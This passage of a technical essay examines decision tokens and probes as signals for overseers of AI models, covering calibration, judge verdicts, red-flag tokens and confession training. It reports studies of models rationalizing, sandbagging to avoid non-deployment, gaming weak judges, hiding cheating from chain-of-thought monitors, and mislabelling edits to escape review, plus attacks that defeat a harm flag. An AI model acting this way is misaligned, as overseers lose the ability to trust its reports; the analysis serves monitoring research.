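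The result does not hold for every task. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that could use all of the reasoning so far, and found that the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. This supports Boppana and colleagues' conclusion about easy questions, because they used a similar kind of probe on a version of the same benchmark. The objection is also weaker against probes that read the activations before the reasoning starts, when the model is not about to name an answer.

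Steering may create the behaviour it seems to reveal. Cox and colleagues steered models only on questions they had answered correctly, so every successful flip led to a wrong answer. A sound argument for a wrong answer rarely exists, so a model that is pushed towards one and still has to explain itself must invent a premise or contradict itself. The "Baby Shark" case is similar, because no honest reasoning could justify using the volume control to play a song. Random or unrelated directions had much less effect, which shows that the chosen direction matters, but these controls don't show how often a model rationalizes without steering.

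Wan and colleagues offer some evidence that doesn't rely on steering. The more confident Mistral-7B was in a wrong first guess, the more often its reasoning also supported a wrong answer. It was still fairly good at giving the answer its reasoning supported, so most of these errors arose while it wrote the reasoning. This pattern is consistent with rationalization, but it would also appear if the model lacked a fact it needed for both its first guess and its reasoning.

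### What this means for decision tokens

A refusal token works much like a probe. To compute the token's probability, the network compares its final activations with a list of numbers stored for that token, much as a probe compares them with w. Training a model to produce [refuse] therefore gives it a built-in way to read out whatever its activations already contain about refusing. The token may reveal an early decision that would have led to the same reply without the token.

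Unlike an ordinary probe's output, the decision token stays in the context and can affect the reply. A developer could force the opposite token to see whether it can change the outcome. This wouldn't show whether the token makes a difference in ordinary use, where it usually agrees with the activations. To find that out, the developer could block both decision tokens and see whether the model still refuses the same requests.

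If the token comes after the reasoning, the developer can check whether the reasoning affects it by measuring the token's probability before and after the reasoning. If the probability goes from 0.97 to 0.98 on nearly every harmful request, the reasoning uses more compute but barely changes the decision on those requests. Prompts where it moves from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 are the ones that need reasoning. A developer could save money by having the model reason only when the first measurement is uncertain, but this would miss cases where the model is confident and wrong. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning often fails to correct those cases anyway.

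Esakkiraja and colleagues propose changing the training instead, though they have not yet tested the idea. They would penalise a model when a probe can confidently predict its action before it reasons. This might make the reasoning matter more, but the penalty would also apply on easy prompts, where an early decision does no harm. A model could also lower the penalty by representing its decision in a form that the probe can't read.

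## What a monitor can learn from a decision token

Like a probe, a decision token can give an overseer a forecast before the model writes its reply. The forecast is useful only if the text agrees with the token, the token's probability is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model goes on to do what the token states, and both the agreement and the calibration survive further training.

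Suppose an agent that works on a company's files opens each task with [edit] if it is going to change files and [read] if it is only going to look at them. An overseer reviews the tasks marked [edit] and lets the rest through. These are the results for 1,000 tasks:

| Token | Changed files | Changed nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| [edit] | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| [read] | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

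The overseer misses 10 of the 100 tasks that changed files, or 10%. False alarms occur on only 30 of the 900 harmless tasks, or 3.3%, but make up a quarter of the reviews. The token matches the behaviour in 96% of tasks, but an agent that always wrote [read] would match in 90%, and the overseer would miss every change.

Now suppose the agent picks its token by greedy decoding, and the overseer also records the probability of [edit]:

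| Probability of [edit] | Tasks | Average probability | Tasks that changed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 800 | 0.01 | 2 (0.25%) |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 80 | 0.20 | 8 (10%) |
| Above 0.5 | 120 | 0.95 | 90 (75%) |

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between probability and frequency, weighted by the number of cases:

0.8 × 0.0075 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.038

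An average error of 3.8 percentage points looks small, but the error is 20 points in the group that the overseer reviews.

A badly calibrated probability can still rank tasks well. If the overseer reviewed every task with a probability above 0.1, they would catch 98 of the 100 changes, with 102 false alarms instead of 30. Calibration matters more if the overseer sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed change against the harm of a false alarm.

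Guard models, which screen conversations for harmful content, already give their verdicts as tokens such as "safe" and "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points on users' prompts and 11.4 on models' replies, and several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On prompts written to get around safety training, a guard called WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score of 0.93, but had a calibration error of 34.9 points. A developer therefore has to measure calibration separately from accuracy.

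### Reading a judge's first token

When a judge model compares two responses, X and Y, a program can get a verdict from the probabilities of the option letters as the judge's first token. If the program takes the more probable letter, it always gets a verdict, even if the judge was about to write something other than an option letter.

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared this forced reading with the verdicts that judges reached in writing. They tested five judges with up to 8 billion parameters and measured position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. They showed each pair of responses in both orders and counted how often the verdict flipped.

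The prompt asked for exactly one character. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini opened with a verdict in both orders on more than 97% of pairs, but three Qwen3 judges failed to do so on 12% to 49% of pairs from a set of mostly technical questions. Qwen3-8B opened with a verdict on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were changed to 1 and 2.

On the 924 pairs where a judge had not opened with a verdict, the forced reading flipped 89.7% of the time and the written verdict flipped 47.5% of the time. The written verdict's rate is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so these judges probably could barely tell which response was better. The forced reading obscured this because it almost always favored the response shown first, which accounted for 827 of its 829 flips.

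Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two methods in seven of ten conditions, so someone who only used the verdicts would hardly notice the problem. But checking the judge for position bias would give an inflated figure.

A judge can also open with a verdict and then argue for the other response. On 5.5% of the pairs that Villuri and colleagues checked for Qwen3-4B, the judge wrote X but concluded that response Y followed the instruction better. The rate was 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and zero for Llama. Phi-3.5-mini nearly always opened with a verdict, so a judge that follows the format may still contradict its opening verdict.

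Multiple-choice tests have similar problems. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two. The first token may not be one of the options, or it may only look like one, as "A" does in "A possible answer could be C". In the paper's MMLU tests, starting each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and letting the model continue raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and improved that model's calibration. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

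Training the judge to start with a special verdict token should be more reliable, and the token can't be mistaken for the word "A". The judge would still have no clear preference on some pairs, but it could learn to give each verdict a probability near one half in those cases.

A judge trained to give its verdict first would choose before comparing the responses in writing, and the comparison might favour the response it rejected. If the verdict and the argument matched in every training example, the judge would learn to defend its verdict. Its arguments would contradict its verdicts less often, but an overseer would lose the evidence that the first choice was wrong.

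Putting the verdict after the reasoning can make its token useless for measuring uncertainty, because the model has already committed in the text. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges that check claims against evidence and return one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. One open-weight judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote its reasoning first. Its verdict token agreed with the reasoning, but over 279 responses the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998.

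The uncertainty is still there, but it lies in which reasoning the model happens to write. If e is the reasoning, the overall probability of verdict c is an average over all the reasoning the model could have written:

p(c | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) × p(c | x, e)

Suppose seven of ten sampled replies end in "refuted", and the word has a probability near 1 in each of those seven. A fair estimate of the probability that a reply ends in "refuted" is then 0.7, but an overseer has to generate all ten complete replies to get it.

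Xu also ran the same model with the same prompts and greedy decoding on two hosting services. The verdicts differed in 22% of cases. An overseer who calibrates a token on one service should check the calibration again after moving to another, even if the model has the same name.

### Choices that the token leaves out

A token can state the answer correctly without showing that the model chose between conflicting sources to reach it. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small Qwen model questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. While the model was answering, a direction in its activations identified which document it was using, with an AUROC of 0.994. Steering along this direction raised the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, while steering along a random direction had almost no effect.

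Assefa and Cho then told the model to mention any conflict between the documents. It did so in 35.3% of 1,500 answers, or 40% excluding the roughly 12% that were cut off before they finished. The activations that predicted whether the model would mention the conflict were in a later layer than those that identified its source, and were most informative just before the answer began. Steering towards disclosure made the model mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had failed to, so it could sometimes report the conflict but did not do so by default.

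The model had only 0.8 billion parameters, but Xu found a related problem in much stronger ones. On 150 claims that the dataset labelled as having conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra returned "supported" or "refuted" for 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 for 45, although "conflicting" was a permitted verdict and the prompt explained when to use it. Xu then asked each model, in a new conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of its 44 claims and Claude for 28 of its 45, with a quotation for each side. On claims with one-sided evidence that the models had judged correctly, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes only 8% of the time and Claude only 12%.

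The question draws attention to the conflict, so the judges may not have detected it when they chose their verdicts. Still, giving a model a token for "conflicting" doesn't ensure it will use the token when it should.

The model itself, rather than its sources, may also influence an answer. *Value Leakage*, by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), describes a user who is considering investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. A token that stated the estimate would accurately report the answer but not what had influenced it.

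### Asking too early

A monitor may want the decision before a reasoning model has finished. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared two ways of getting an early answer. They cut off the reasoning 10% of the way through, then either let the model continue freely eight times or added "Therefore, the final answer is" to make it answer at once.

For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, at least six of the eight free continuations reached the right answer on about 70% of problems, while the forced answer was right on only 34%. On 208 of the 500 problems, the continuations succeeded and the forced answer failed. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. On another, the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value, instead of the final answer, 256.

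Wang and Zhu describe this as the model knowing the answer before it can say it. But a free continuation also lets the model finish the calculation, so a correct answer may show only that the model could solve the problem. On MATH-500, eight continuations of the early reasoning were hardly better than eight attempts from scratch, which supports the simpler explanation. The early text mattered much more on graduate-level science questions.

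An answer forced before the model finishes reasoning can be a poor forecast of its eventual decision. Training might improve the forecast if the developer labels each early cut-off point with the model's later decision. The token would then predict the outcome of the reasoning instead of giving a result the model hasn't yet worked out.

### Flags that appear during the reply

Maini and colleagues introduced their harmfulness tag during pretraining. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) added a similar token to three small chat models by fine-tuning:

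1. Collect harmful replies by disabling the model's refusals.
2. Insert the red flag token at a random position in each reply, more often near the start.
3. Train the model to predict the flag at each position up to that point.
4. Train it to continue after the flag as the original model would have continued without it.
5. Train it to behave like the original model in harmless conversations.

The loss adds up three terms, each with its own weight:

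loss = a × (loss on the flag) + b × (change in the text after the flag) + c × (change in harmless replies)

The two changes are measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when the new model gives the same probabilities as the original. The model doesn't learn to refuse, so the provider has to monitor the flag and block the reply.

The provider reads the flag's probability instead of waiting for the model to emit the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the model refused or the flag's probability passed a threshold, which was 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for the third. These thresholds are far too low to mean "probably harmful", so the probability works as a ranking rather than a calibrated estimate. Someone who read only the sampled text could easily miss this signal.

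The method caught nearly all attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the reply or asked up to 16 times. Attackers who could alter the model's activations did better. Deleting the direction associated with refusal defeated the flag on two of the three models.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version with the flag always in the first position, which makes it a decision token for harm. This version worked almost as well as the movable flag against most attacks. But when an attacker fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples and the provider then added the flag training as a separate set of weight changes, the fixed flag did clearly worse than the movable one, which still separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

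This is encouraging for the third requirement, but the provider added the flag after the attack, so the experiment doesn't show that a flag already in the model would survive the same fine-tuning. The flag also depends on its training data, so it could miss damage an agent does through ordinary-looking actions that don't resemble any of the harmful replies in that data.

### Confessions after the answer

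A report written after the answer can cover everything the model did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write such reports. After the answer, a system message asks for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation.

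In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. The file-editing agent would score 1% on the same measure, because 10 of its 1,000 tasks contained an unreported change, yet it left 10% of its changes unreported. For GPT-5 Thinking, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess in about 9% of the cases where it misbehaved if it misbehaved half the time, or 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

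OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the weak judge increasingly accepted those sentences. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

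In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of passing its tests by cheating, so cheating earns more reward. A false denial might also get past the confession judge half the time, but an admission that points to the cheating is easy to check. If the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, honesty earns more. They present this as a hypothesis, and it applies best to misbehaviour that the model recognises. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion about what the model had done or what the instructions meant.

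Training also mostly made the model more definite. After training, it less often wrote that it was unsure whether the bad behaviour had occurred, and more often listed the behaviour as a failure to meet an objective. Some of this improvement may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

Results got worse on one test, which checked for deliberately poor performance. The prompt included a warning that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, the model reported giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

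When Barak and colleagues compared confessions with the chain of thought, monitors that read the confession often did worse, though on some tests the confession helped. Many of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to report. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but omit problems nobody thought to ask about.

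The other weakness of a confession is that it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting files. Agents can report misbehavior earlier. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave, and undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 fell from 56% to 6%.

### Whether models state what they learn

Confession training rewards accurate reports directly, but ordinary reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final decision, so the model may learn a rule without stating it. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a preliminary experiment with a 7-billion-parameter chat model that acted as a loan officer. The model wrote its reasoning and then "approve" or "reject". Training rewarded it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American one.

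After training, the model followed the rule for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its replies, almost the same as before, but only to describe the applicant and never as a reason. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

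The researchers then took 1,200 replies whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt and kept the reasoning fixed. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The recommendations therefore depended mostly on the written reasoning, even though it didn't mention that nationality had shaped it. So even if editing a model's reasoning changes its decision, the reasoning may still be incomplete.

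The model may have avoided citing nationality because its earlier training discouraged discrimination. It also never cited nationality before the experiment, so reinforcement learning had no such explanations to reinforce. With other rules, such as approving people by age or occupation, training tended to make the model cite the factor more often if citing it had initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. These increases and decreases were small.

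In this experiment, a decision token would have predicted each recommendation almost perfectly without giving the reason. But short labels are easy to count, so an overseer who compared the approval rates for Canadians and Americans would find the bias at once. They could miss it even if they read every explanation.

### Rewarding or penalising the token

Suppose the developer of the file-editing agent wants fewer edits and subtracts a small penalty, d, whenever it writes [edit]. Finishing a task that needs an edit earns 1. The agent then has three options:

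- write [edit], make the change and earn 1 − d
- write [read], make the change anyway and earn 1
- write [read], change nothing and earn 0

For any penalty d between 0 and 1, the false label earns the most. Checks can restore the incentive to be honest. If the developer catches a fraction q of false labels and subtracts m for each one caught, a false label earns 1 − qm on average, and the honest label earns more when qm is greater than d. With a penalty of 0.1 and checks that catch 5% of false labels, m has to exceed 2, which is twice the value of the task.

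This calculation shows which behaviour the reward favours, but training doesn't always produce that behaviour. Training can reinforce a false label only if the agent sometimes writes it, and the agent in the example already writes [read] before an edit in 10 of 1,000 tasks.

AutoThink's model labelled some long replies as direct answers, which shows that models can exploit such rewards. *Do models say what they learn?* cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which training against a chain-of-thought monitor could lead a model to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Penalising a model when its decision token reveals bad behaviour would plausibly have the same effect, but neither experiment tested that.

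Rewarding agreement between the token and the behaviour is safer, and OpenAI's results with a weak judge suggest that rewarding accurate reports can work. But an agent that wrote [read] by mistake might skip a necessary change to keep its reward, which would make the agent less useful even though the token became more accurate.

To avoid this, a developer could leave the token out of the reward and train it separately on records of what the agent did. If the agent changes files in a fraction f of similar tasks and gives [edit] a probability p, the average loss on the token is

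−f × ln p − (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when p equals f, so the training favours calibrated probabilities. The developer would have to repeat the training whenever other training changed the agent's behaviour. This is practical for [edit] and [read] because a program can log which files changed. A token for the agent's reason for acting is much harder to train this way, because the log doesn't contain the reason.
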